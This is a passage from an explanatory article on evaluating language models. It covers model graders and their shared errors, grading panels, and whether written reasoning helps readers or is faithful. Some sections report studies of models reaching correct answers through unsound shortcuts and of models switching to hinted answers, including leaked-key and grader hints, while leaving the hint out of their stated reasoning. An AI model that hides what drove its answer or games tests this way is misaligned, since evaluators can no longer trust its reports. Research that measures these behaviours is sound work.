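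They also compared each grader's F1 score on questions it could and could not answer itself. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 of 89 percent on the questions it answered correctly and 33 percent on the others. This gap is not strong evidence that a grader has to know the answer, because the answering model also tends to miss the questions that the grader misses, and F1 falls when few responses are correct. If 80 percent of the responses were correct in the first group and 20 percent in the second, a grader that accepted every response would also score 89 and 33 percent.

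Lin and colleagues measured the correlation between a grader's answering a question correctly and its grading a response to that question correctly, controlling for whether the response was right. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of grader and dataset, and never reached 0.5. When grading, the models apparently made little use of their ability to answer the questions.

The proposed remedy is to have the grader answer the question first, then include its answer in the grading prompt as the reference. This should help it catch more errors on questions it can solve, because it has a specific answer to compare the response with. But when its own answer is wrong, it may reject a correct response for not matching, a risk that Lin and colleagues point out.

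With this method, the correlation rose by about 0.35 on average. Much of that rise is built into the design, because a grader that compares responses with its own answer will usually be right when that answer is right. The F1 score is a more informative measure of grading quality, and on MMLU-Pro, answering first improved it for graders that could answer more than half of the questions themselves. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ on other datasets. The method therefore suits a strong grader on a familiar kind of question. On a new benchmark, a grader that solves only 20 percent of the items could reject most of the correct answers.

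### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

The difficulty of the question is only part of the problem. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separated it from the strength of the model answering the question. The study had each of 15 models (GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters) answer questions and grade the answers of all 15. There were 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 questions from MMLU-Pro and 901 questions on reasoning in ordinary language.

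Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and the researchers drew eight of these responses, four correct and four incorrect where possible. The grader received the problem and one response, wrote out its reasoning, and gave a verdict. The researchers then checked the verdicts against reference answers that the grader did not have. They defined a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it.

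Graders recognised correct answers much less often on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi report that graders in this study rejected 49.0 percent of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent in the easiest. Graders often wrote their own solution for comparison, and on hard problems that solution was often wrong. Zhou and colleagues found such a mistake in 39.1 percent of the false rejections on hard problems, so most of them must have had some other cause. The rate at which graders caught wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty.

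That rate depended instead on which model had written the answer. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every answering model had got wrong at least once. The pattern held in all three subject areas and for nearly all the graders. Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make visible slips, whereas a strong model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake.

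Errors in the answer keys may exaggerate the fall. When a correct answer is recorded as an error because the key is wrong, a grader that accepts it appears to have failed, and such cases make up a larger share of a strong model's recorded errors. But wrong keys are unlikely to explain the whole fall. If the grader rejects 5 percent of correct answers, about four in five of Qwen3-32B's recorded errors would have to be correct answers for wrong keys alone to lower the rate from 68 to 17 percent.

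A grader this lenient can hardly distinguish between strong models. Suppose it accepts 98 percent of correct answers and 83 percent of wrong ones. A model with a true accuracy of 80 percent then scores 95.0 percent and one with 90 percent scores 96.5 percent, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 1.5.

Using a better grader has limited benefits. Across all problems, models that solved more also graded better. But on hard mathematics problems, the average of their accuracy on correct responses and their accuracy on incorrect ones levelled off at about 65 percent, where guessing would give 50. Zhou and colleagues also used graders as filters, discarding every response that the grader rejected. For the strongest answering models, this raised the share of correct responses by at most about 10 percentage points, and filtering with GPT-4o helped little more than filtering with Qwen2.5-7B.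 Weaker answering models gained more. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o narrowed the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

The best models are now much more capable than these graders and could solve many of the problems that misled them. The difficulty is likely to return whenever the newest models attempt questions that no available grader can answer.

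### Models that grade their own work

When a developer uses one model both to write answers and to grade them, the model might favour its own work, a tendency that researchers call self-preference. Recent evidence comes from Epoch AI, which tests models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the same standards as people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the standard for employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

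This finding concerns comparisons of quality, where a grader has to weigh style, completeness and judgment. It doesn't show that a model will mark its own wrong answer to a factual question as correct. A model may well do so, but not necessarily because it prefers its own answers. If it chose A on the coat item because it assumed the percentages cancel out, it will probably make the same mistake when grading and accept A from any model.

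Zhou and colleagues cite a finding by Lu and colleagues that correct-or-incorrect grading works particularly well when the grader and the answering model come from different families. This could be because graders prefer familiar text or because related models make the same mistakes. One test would be to give a grader its own wrong answers and other models' responses with the same wrong answers. If it accepted its own more often, that would suggest a preference for familiar text. Whichever explanation is right, a reference answer should reduce the problem if the grader follows it.

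A model's later agreement with its own answer is also poor evidence that the answer is right. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something with a stated property and then tested whether they treated it as having that property. For example, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solve it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models averaged only 0.40 on this test. Across all the tests, the more consistent models were more likely to repeat clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after allowing for benchmark performance. Ten models are too few to show why, but the result is a warning against choosing a grader for its consistency.

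### Two graders that make the same mistakes

If a model shouldn't grade alone, an obvious step is to add a grader from another company. Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *CulturalRiddles* for a benchmark of 6,191 riddles that native speakers wrote for 62 communities. One German riddle asks for the name of "the German 9/11". The reference answer is "Schicksalstag" (day of fate), the name for 9 November, which becomes 9/11 when the day is written first, as it is in Germany.

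Native speakers graded most of the answers from 28 model configurations. They had a reference answer but could accept other valid answers, such as "Schicksalstag der Deutschen". Two model graders, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, received the same information and scored most of the remaining answers. Their scores counted only when they matched.

On 4,018 answers that two people had graded, both model graders agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other. Kappa was 0.79 to 0.81 between each model and each person, and 0.80 between the two people. But the models shared about two-thirds of their errors. If their errors had been independent, the second model would have misgraded the answers the first got wrong only as often as it misgraded answers overall, which must have been far less than two-thirds of the time.

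Some of the shared errors favoured strong models. Both graders accepted 9.0 percent of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9 percent of those from GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right about 79 percent of the time, so these acceptances would have added just under 2 points to its score if the two graders had marked all its answers. Each grader also wrongly rejected 25 to 29 percent of the valid answers that differed from the reference, compared with about 5 percent of the answers that people had simply labelled correct, so a model that uses a less common name for something loses points.

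Some of these errors may really be human mistakes. People disagreed about a fair number of answers, and when two models agree against one person, the person may be wrong.

Disagreement between the two model graders was still useful. When they disagreed about whether an answer was correct, the two human annotators also disagreed 27 percent of the time, 8.4 times as often as when the models agreed. Nguyen and colleagues recommend sending such answers to native speakers. This finds doubtful cases but misses every error that the two model graders share.

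### How many votes a panel is worth

The usual argument for a larger panel, like the earlier calculation for three annotators, assumes that graders make independent errors. Suppose each grader gives the wrong verdict on 100 of 1,000 answers. If the errors are independent, the majority verdict of three graders is wrong on only 28. Now suppose all three graders are wrong on the same 60 answers, and each grader's other 40 errors are spread independently over the remaining 940. The majority verdict is then wrong on all 60 of those answers and rarely wrong on the rest.

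| | Independent errors | 60 errors common to all |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts, one grader | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong verdicts, majority of three | 28 | 65 |
| Wrong verdicts, majority of nine | 1 | 60 |
| Wrong among unanimous verdicts of three | 1 of 730 | 60 of 885 |

Adding graders removes the scattered errors but can't bring the total below 60. A unanimous verdict is also wrong about once in 15 cases when graders share errors, compared with about once in 700 when their errors are independent.

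Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses this loss as an effective number of votes. For k graders,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between two graders' errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when they always coincide. In the example with shared errors, φ is about 0.57, so three graders count as 1.4 independent votes and nine count as 1.6.

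Kohli asked nine models from seven families to decide, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models gave 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. Five models gave 1.96, and at this correlation no number of models could give more than 2.6.

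The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time. On two other sets of sentences, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. However, an evaluator needs correct labels to identify the best model. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

Graders from different companies still made similar errors. Each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from two companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the closest at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors more alike. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy barely helped.

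Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may reflect a reasonable reading that most people didn't choose. Ambiguity can't explain them all, because the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on the pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed. On a different task, choosing the better of two responses, the panel was worth 1.99 votes. Neither task is the same as checking an answer against a key, so the exact numbers may not apply there.

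*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested panels of graders on answer checking. Sixteen small models were given the reference answers, and each graded 64,824 responses from eight benchmarks. The best was right 89.55 percent of the time. If three graders were each right 89 percent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 96.6 percent of the time. In the experiment, voting added only 0.06 percentage points. The verdicts treated as correct came from a program that compared answers with the key, so any mistakes it made would look like errors shared by all the graders and would reduce the measured benefit of voting.

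Laddha and colleagues also let three graders criticise one another's verdicts for up to five rounds, and accuracy fell in every configuration they tried. Although graders can correct one another in a debate, a mistaken grader can also persuade the others.

### Running the same grader again

A single grader can also give the same answer different grades on different runs. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, which removes most of this variation. But Laddha and colleagues had to leave the randomness on for models that always reason before answering, because those models didn't produce valid outputs without it.

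Scores can hide this variation. Suppose a grader gives the same verdict every time on 900 of 1,000 answers and is equally likely to accept or reject each of the other 100. Two runs will disagree on about 50 answers, but the number accepted will typically vary by only about 5, or half a percentage point. To measure the variation, an evaluator has to grade the same answers several times and compare the individual verdicts.

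Running a grader several times and taking the majority verdict removes some random errors, but it makes the errors that occur in most runs more frequent. With three runs, the majority is wrong 22 percent of the time if the grader is wrong about an answer in 30 percent of runs, and 78 percent of the time if it is wrong in 70 percent of runs.

More randomness doesn't make different graders more independent either. When Kohli raised the temperature from 0 to 0.5 for all nine models, the panel's accuracy went from 72.0 to 71.8 percent and its effective votes from 2.18 to 2.17. Individual verdicts may have changed more than these totals show, but the models still made mistakes on largely the same items.

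## What the answering model's written analysis shows

Evaluators ask for a written analysis because it may make the answer more accurate, help a reader check the answer, or reveal how the model reached it. The evidence that it improves accuracy is fairly strong. Whether it helps a reader depends on the reader, and researchers disagree about how much of the model's actual reasoning it reveals.

### Asking for an explanation

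Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested the effect on accuracy with 60 problems in graduate microeconomics, each with one verified answer and a step-by-step reference solution. Each problem had an original version and a version with an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, that left the answer unchanged. Akimitsu sent both versions to 38 models, with and without the sentence "Provide a complete explanation.", and repeated every request five times. Grok 4.3, given the reference answer and solution, graded most of the 45,402 usable responses. A second model grader from another company gave the same verdict on 97.6 percent of a sample of the responses to the explanation prompt.

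The table shows the results in percent. The last column gives what Akimitsu calls coherence, the share of responses whose final answer follows from their reasoning.

| Problem | Explanation requested | Correct answer | Correct reasoning | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 55.2 | | |
| Original | Yes | 62.2 | 57.9 | 85.9 |
| With irrelevant passage | No | 43.6 | | |
| With irrelevant passage | Yes | 49.1 | 45.9 | 84.6 |

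Across both versions, asking for an explanation raised accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.6. Explaining may have a larger effect than asking, because the models explained 58.3 percent of their answers without being asked and 92.8 percent when asked. If asking helped only by producing the extra explanations, each one raised the chance of a correct answer by about 0.062 / 0.345, or 18 points. This estimate is rough because 17 of the models reason in separate text before they answer, whether or not they then show an explanation. Forbidding reasoning altogether can lower accuracy more, as in the school mathematics test where models lost about 30 points when they had to write only the final answer.

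A coherent explanation is weak evidence that an answer is right, and a reader who checks only that the conclusion follows from the working would accept many wrong answers. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, the irrelevant passage cut accuracy by 13 points and correct reasoning by 12, but coherence by only 1. At least 84.6 − 49.1 = 35.5 percent of the responses to the altered problems were therefore coherent but wrong, which is at least 42 percent of the coherent responses. Even on the original problems, at least 28 percent of the coherent responses had the wrong answer.

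Writing out the steps did not help the models notice that the passage was irrelevant. Their accuracy fell by 11.6 points without the request for an explanation and by 13.1 points with it, a difference that could easily be chance. It fell by 11.4 points for models that reason by default and by 13.9 points for models with no reasoning mode, a difference that could also be chance. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models.

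Lenient grading is unlikely to explain the loss, because the loss was larger on answers that a simple rule could mark (21 points) than on the rest (10 points). A more serious concern is that some of the added passages may be relevant. If a passage made a second reading of the problem reasonable, some of the "wrong" answers would be defensible. Few readers can check this, because Akimitsu shares the problems only on request to keep them out of training data.

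### Right answers with unsound reasoning

In the economics experiment, correct answers were only 3 to 4 points more common than correct reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a far wider gap in olympiad mathematics in *Right Is Not Enough*. They collected solutions from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models whose training had rewarded correct final answers. For 146 problems with a definite answer, mathematics graduate students with competition experience checked the solutions for errors against the official ones. Three annotators reviewed each label in turn.

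| Source of problems | Problems | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a training dataset | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 |

The models answered 80.1 percent of the problems correctly, but only 49.6 percent of those correct answers had sound reasoning. None of the correct answers to the IMO problems did. The paper's introduction describes 57.7 percent of the sampled OpenMathReasoning solutions as flawed, but in the results table that figure is the share of correct OpenMathReasoning answers that had sound reasoning.

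Every step of a solution had to follow from the problem and the earlier steps, so one calculation error was enough to fail it. Solutions also failed for circular arguments and for general claims that the model had guessed from a few examples. The 59 unsound solutions could therefore range from lucky guesses to almost complete arguments with one error, which are very different evidence about whether the model can solve such problems.

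*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures for a narrower fault. In the paper, a correct answer counts as a "solution hack" if the model uses a shortcut, such as guessing, numerical search or trying candidates, at an essential step in place of the reasoning the item is meant to test. A method that differs from the reference solution is acceptable if experts would regard it as legitimate. For example, the model may try possible roots of an equation if it covers every possibility, but not if it stops at the first value that fits without ruling out the others.

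These shortcuts were more common on harder problems. The rate was 2.2 percent on ordinary mathematics problems, 28.3 percent on olympiad problems and 37.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam. Depending on the model, 8.2 to 44.1 percent of correct answers used a shortcut. Excluding those answers can change a ranking. GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 48.1 percent and Kimi-K3 46.9 percent, but 21 percent of GPT-5.5's correct answers used a shortcut, compared with 11 percent of Kimi-K3's. Without those answers, GPT-5.5 scores 48.1 × 0.79 = 38.0 percent and Kimi-K3 scores 41.7 percent.

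An automatic detector produced these rates, and it is not very accurate. Ren and colleagues had experts with doctorates label 300 solutions without seeing the detector's results. The experts and the detector agreed on about 75 percent of the solutions. The experts found shortcuts in 35.2 percent, and the detector caught 61.2 percent of those. Ren and colleagues conclude that their rates are lower bounds. But the detector flagged 32.4 percent of the solutions, and both it and the experts found shortcuts in only 21.5 percent (0.612 × 35.2), so the experts disagreed with about a third of its flags. Where real shortcuts are rare, false flags could outnumber missed shortcuts and make the reported rate too high.

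One example from Ren and colleagues also shows that a shortcut can be valid. The problem gives a 32-digit number that is the product of six consecutive primes and asks for the primes. The model took the sixth root, tested odd numbers near 200,162 and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it bypasses the intended number theory, and the problem is a poor test of number theory if a search can solve it. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the matching product proves that the answer is right.

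Telling models not to use shortcuts reduced shortcut use, but it also reduced correct answers reached without shortcuts. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the strongest instruction cut accuracy from 50.6 to 37.3 percent, and the models declined to answer 27.3 percent of the time. Of the 13.3 points lost, 7.3 came from shortcuts and 6.0 from answers that the detector classified as properly derived, which fell from 41.2 to 35.2 percent.

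The best models can now write complete arguments when the grading requires them. In the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), five models attempted the six problems of the 2026 IMO. A proof earned 7 points if complete and 0 if any essential step lacked a proof. A different frontier model audited each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 completed the contest both in its developer's coding agent and in AutoFyn, a separate program for running models on long tasks. The other four models never solved Problem 3 in 18 attempts across both systems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) also reports strong results on difficult proof contests, though some open models left out important details or wrote hard-to-follow paragraphs.

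This is a large improvement, in little more than a year, over the 13 IMO answers that Guo and colleagues examined, none of which were sound. It also makes the shortcuts harder to interpret, because a model that takes one when only the final answer counts may still be capable of a full derivation. To find out, an evaluator has to ask for the derivation and grade it, preferably not only against the reference solution, since reference solutions are often faulty.

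### Whether an explanation helps a reader

A sound explanation is useful to a reader only if it helps them decide whether to accept the answer. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a way to measure this. A rater, who can be a person or a model, first sees a question and an answer and judges whether the answer is correct. A rater then judges the same answer with the model's justification included. Each response falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the answer is correct and whether the first verdict was right:

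| | First verdict right | First verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | TP: the rater accepted it | FN: the rater rejected it |
| Answer wrong | TN: the rater rejected it | FP: the rater accepted it |

In each cell, v is the share of responses that the rater judges correctly after reading the justification. Balanced verifiability is the average of the four shares:

v_bal = (v_TP + v_FN + v_TN + v_FP) / 4

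On the coat item, a rater who at first accepts the wrong answer A puts the response in the FP cell. A justification with the line "20 percent of 120 is 24" might reveal the mistake, but one with only "the two changes cancel" probably wouldn't. Because the four cells have equal weight, a rater can't get a high score by trusting a model that is usually right. Someone who accepts every answer from a model with 90 percent accuracy is right 90 percent of the time, but their v_bal is only 0.5, because they score 1 in both cells with correct answers and 0 in both cells with wrong ones.

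Zhu and colleagues tried this with 19 undergraduates and three small models as raters, using 40 competition problems and one model response to each. Each student judged eight answers without justifications and eight different answers with them. Students had no scratch paper or calculator. The models judged all 40 answers with and without justifications, either immediately or after up to 256 tokens of their own reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments.

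| Raters | Answer alone | Answer alone, after reasoning | With justification | With justification, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 83.6 | | 80.9 | |
| Models | 55.0 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 90.8 |

The model raters' accuracy rose from 55.0 to 84.8 percent with the justifications, but on an ordinary sample of responses they would probably have started higher and gained less. Zhu and colleagues chose the items, ten for each cell, based on the raters' own immediate verdicts on the answers alone. The set therefore contained 20 responses that the raters had judged correctly and 20 that they had misjudged, so their starting accuracy had to be close to 50 percent.

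The second column is a fairer comparison. Raters that reasoned briefly about the problem reached 85.0 percent without seeing a justification, so reading one helped about as much as brief reasoning. Raters that did both reached 90.8 percent, which suggests that the justification still helps, though with three raters and 40 items the extra 6 points amount to about seven judgments.

The students' small decline is even less certain. They made about 145 judgments in each condition, so a fall of 2.7 percentage points is about four answers, which could easily be due to chance. They had also passed a screening test in judging mathematical solutions, and their pay depended partly on accuracy. People who can already work out the answer have little to gain from an explanation. The study doesn't show how much a justification helps or misleads the readers who need it most, those who can't solve the problem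 themselves.

In a larger test with only model raters, justifications helped the raters confirm right answers much more than catch wrong ones. The raters first judged Llama 3.1 8B's answers to MMLU questions without the justifications. After reading the justifications, they still accepted 94 percent of the correct answers they had accepted before, but rejected only 29 percent of the wrong answers they had accepted.

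Zhu and colleagues also compared seven answering models and found that the more accurate ones tended to have lower verifiability, mainly because raters missed more of their wrong answers. This agrees with the earlier finding that graders catch fewer errors from strong models. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training makes explanations more persuasive, and they have some evidence from a single model. After developers trained Tulu 3.1 8B with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour the preferred response in each pair, v_FP on school mathematics problems fell from 0.717 to 0.602.

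The comparison between models is weaker evidence. Each benchmark contributed 200 questions, so a model that gets 95 percent right has only ten wrong answers, and these are split between two cells that make up half the measure. The ten are likely to be on the hardest questions, where any explanation would be difficult to check, and some may be correct answers marked wrong because of an error in the answer key.

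Rewriting the justifications in a clearer style did not reliably help. Simpler language reduced verifiability on school mathematics by 0.06 to 0.08, perhaps because it removed details that a rater could check. Making the less confident answers sound uncertain had little effect. Adding information from outside the justification did help. For mathematics, a model compared the response with several alternatives and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones, which raised it by 0.03 to 0.09. In both cases the reader relies partly on a second opinion, so the gain does not show that the original explanation was easier to check.

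### Hints that the analysis leaves out

An explanation can be sound and easy to check without being faithful, because the model may have chosen the answer for some other reason. The usual test is to give the model a reason that the researcher controls. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. For each question and hint, the procedure was:

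1. The model answers the question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. If its answer changes to that option, Young counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. A second model reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. On the coat item, the hint might be that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. If a model switches from B to A because of the hint but writes only that equal percentages cancel, its reasoning is missing the hint that changed its answer.

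Over five kinds of hint, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of 10,276 influenced answers. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did little to predict it. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 |
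| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9 |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4 |

In some of the unacknowledged cases, the hint may not have influenced the answer. Models can change their answers between identical runs, even at temperature zero. In Akimitsu's trials, DeepSeek-R1 did so on about one problem in five. Young ran each question once with each hint, so an answer that changed to the hinted option by chance would count as influenced and unfaithful.

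A sixth hint, which only moved the target option to position A, gives a rough idea of how often answers change by chance. In about 6,000 runs, 186 answers changed to that option. If chance produced as many changes with the first hint in the table, and none of those answers mentioned the hint, the acknowledgment rate among the remaining 464 answers would be about 50 percent instead of 35.5. Running each question twice without a hint would have measured chance changes directly.

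The result also depends on how strictly the second model judges. Young's alternative method accepted a keyword match as an acknowledgment and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. On the same answers, this method gave an overall acknowledgment rate of 82.6 percent. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3 percent instead of 53.9 percent. Much of that gap probably comes from reasoning that mentions the professor without admitting to relying on the opinion. Qwen3.5-27B scored 98.9 percent by one method, ranking first of the 12 models, and 68.3 percent by the other, ranking seventh. Young compared the methods with each other but not with human labels.

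Differences between experiments are just as large. Young found a faithfulness rate of 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1. An earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, on which Young based the design, found 39 percent for the same model and 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young's hints were more explicit, the criteria for acknowledgment differed, and the model may have changed. A faithfulness rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the hints and the judge, and should not be treated as a fixed property of a model.

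Reasoning models write a long working text before a shorter final response, and many products show only the response. Someone who reads only the response will usually not learn about the hint. Using a simple keyword search, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the working texts but only 28.6 percent of the final responses. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 percent of its working texts and in none of its responses. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that a short response leaves out most of the working, especially when the prompt asks only for a choice of option.

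### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that hint experiments fail to distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. An explanation is unfaithful if it misreports what produced the answer, and incomplete if it reports part of the process correctly but leaves out the hint. Any short account of a large computation has to leave things out, so a missing hint does not prove that the rest of the explanation is false.

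They first repeated the usual experiment on three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80 percent of the answers it influenced. They then applied other tests to these apparently unfaithful explanations, including one that replaced the whole explanation with three dots. If the answer changed, the model had been using the explanation. The answer changed for more than 20 percent of the explanations in many settings and for up to 60 percent in one.

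A second experiment separated two routes by which a hint could affect the answer. Let p(question, explanation) be the probability that the model gives the hinted option after reading both. Then

direct effect = p(hinted question, original explanation) − p(plain question, original explanation)

indirect effect = p(plain question, hinted explanation) − p(plain question, original explanation)

The "hinted explanation" is the one the model wrote when it could see the hint. For the coat item, the researchers would remove the professor's opinion but keep the argument that the model wrote while influenced by it. If the model then becomes more likely to answer A, some of the hint's effect comes through the argument. With the professor hint, this indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three datasets, even though the explanations did not mention the professor. The explanations therefore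 affected the models' answers and were not just added after the models had settled on them.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 explanations per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k explanations mentions the hint. With the professor hint, this chance rose to nearly 90 percent at k = 16 for one model and stayed below 50 percent for the other two. They see the rise as a sign that explanations are often incomplete rather than unfaithful. But if each explanation had only a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance across 16 explanations would already be about 89 percent (1 − 0.87¹⁶), and a reader normally sees just one. For hints in metadata or visual marks, extra explanations made little difference in these small models.

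The model used to detect mentions of the hint in explanations was also unreliable. It had a precision of 36 percent and a recall of 31 percent against the researchers' own labels, so it missed about two-thirds of the real mentions. Zaman and Srivastava reran two of their tests on explanations that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held. But their figure of at least 80 percent unfaithful is probably too high because of the missed mentions.

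The objection refutes the claim that explanations have nothing to do with the answers, but it is less helpful to an evaluator who wants to know why a model chose an option. If the model wrote an argument for A because of the professor, that argument may well have helped to produce the answer, but a reader still can't tell from it that the professor was the reason. An incomplete explanation can therefore mislead the evaluator as much as a false one. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the hint test is a useful measure of what models report, and they recommend combining it with tests that alter the explanation.

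### Reading an analysis for signs of guessing

Even an incomplete analysis can contain useful evidence, particularly against the model. In one solution that Ren and colleagues examined, the model writes "I will bet on a small solution I missed", then proposes a value and checks it. An evaluator can reasonably take this as a guess. A confident derivation is weaker evidence in the model's favor, because the model could have recalled the answer and worked backwards.

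In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) read models' written analyses to learn how they choose the right option without seeing the question. They gave 12 models only the answer options from three benchmarks. All the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions. Reasoning before answering significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 model-benchmark combinations when the question was present, but in only 15 of 36 when it was missing.

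One member of the team sorted 180 ARC analyses by strategy, and another checked 20 of them and agreed on 93 percent. Some analyses relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, and these cues were more common in the failures. Others recalled facts, ruled out false options, looked for what the options had in common, or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed at the question, its guess matched the original in meaning 83 percent of the time if it then chose the right option, and 9 percent of the time if it chose a wrong one.

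Choosing the right option without seeing the question can therefore reflect knowledge of the subject rather than a shortcut. A model that can reconstruct a science question from its four options probably knows some science. It may also have seen the item in training. Balepur and colleagues can't rule this out, although none of the reconstructed questions matched the original word for word.

All this assumes the analyses are reasonably faithful. Balepur and colleagues checked this in three ways. The models mostly kept the same answer when they reasoned, another model could predict the chosen option from the analysis more than 90 percent of the time, and the analyses mentioned cues the researchers had planted, such as duplicate options. The prediction test shows only that the analysis and the answer agree, and in the economics experiment they usually agreed even when both were wrong. The planted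 cues are better evidence, but an analysis may mention an obvious duplicate and leave out something subtler. Balepur and colleagues therefore treat the analyses as "soft evidence".

An evaluator can get firmer evidence by changing the item. One ARC question asks which of four things could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine, the keyed answer, and wrote that most of the other things belong in a kitchen. If that was the real reason, the model should fail once the right answer also belongs in a kitchen. Balepur and colleagues replaced the car engine with a gas stove, and the model chose the glass bottle, explaining that the other three had to do with heating or preserving. One item can't show how often the method works, but here the analysis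 led to a testable prediction, and the change also removed a clue from the question.

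## What the grader's written analysis shows

A grader's written analysis may make its verdict easier to check. It may also make the verdict more accurate, but only if the grader writes the analysis first, because an analysis written after the verdict can't change it.

### Before or after the verdict

Suppose a grader without the answer key reads this correct answer to the coat item: "The price goes from 100 to 120 and then falls by 24 to 96, so I choose B." If the evaluator asks for the explanation first, the grader might return:

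```json
{
  "explanation": "20 percent of 120 is 24, and 120 minus 24 is 96. The final price is 4 percent lower, so B is right.",
  "correct": true
}
```

If the evaluator asks for the verdict first, the same grader might return:

```json
{
  "correct": false,
  "explanation": "A rise of 20 percent and a fall of 20 percent cancel out, so the price should be the same as before."
}
```

In the first output, the figures 24 and 96 are already in the text when the model fills in the verdict. In the second, the model fills in the verdict without having done the arithmetic. Even if it did the arithmetic afterwards and found its mistake, the verdict field would still be "false", and a program that reads only that field would record a false rejection.

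A reasoning model may reach its decision in its working text and then only summarize it in the explanation field, even when that field comes before the verdict. An auditor who wants to read the text that could have influenced the verdict therefore needs the working text.

### Whether writing first improves grading

The clearest evidence in favour comes from Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They gave three small Qwen 3 models pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test set in which one response in each pair counts as better. Each model chose between the responses with its reasoning mode on and off, and saw every pair in both orders. The team also tried other ways of helping the models without reasoning. These are the results for the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, in percent correct:

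| Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1.0 |
| Seven worked examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 8.2 |
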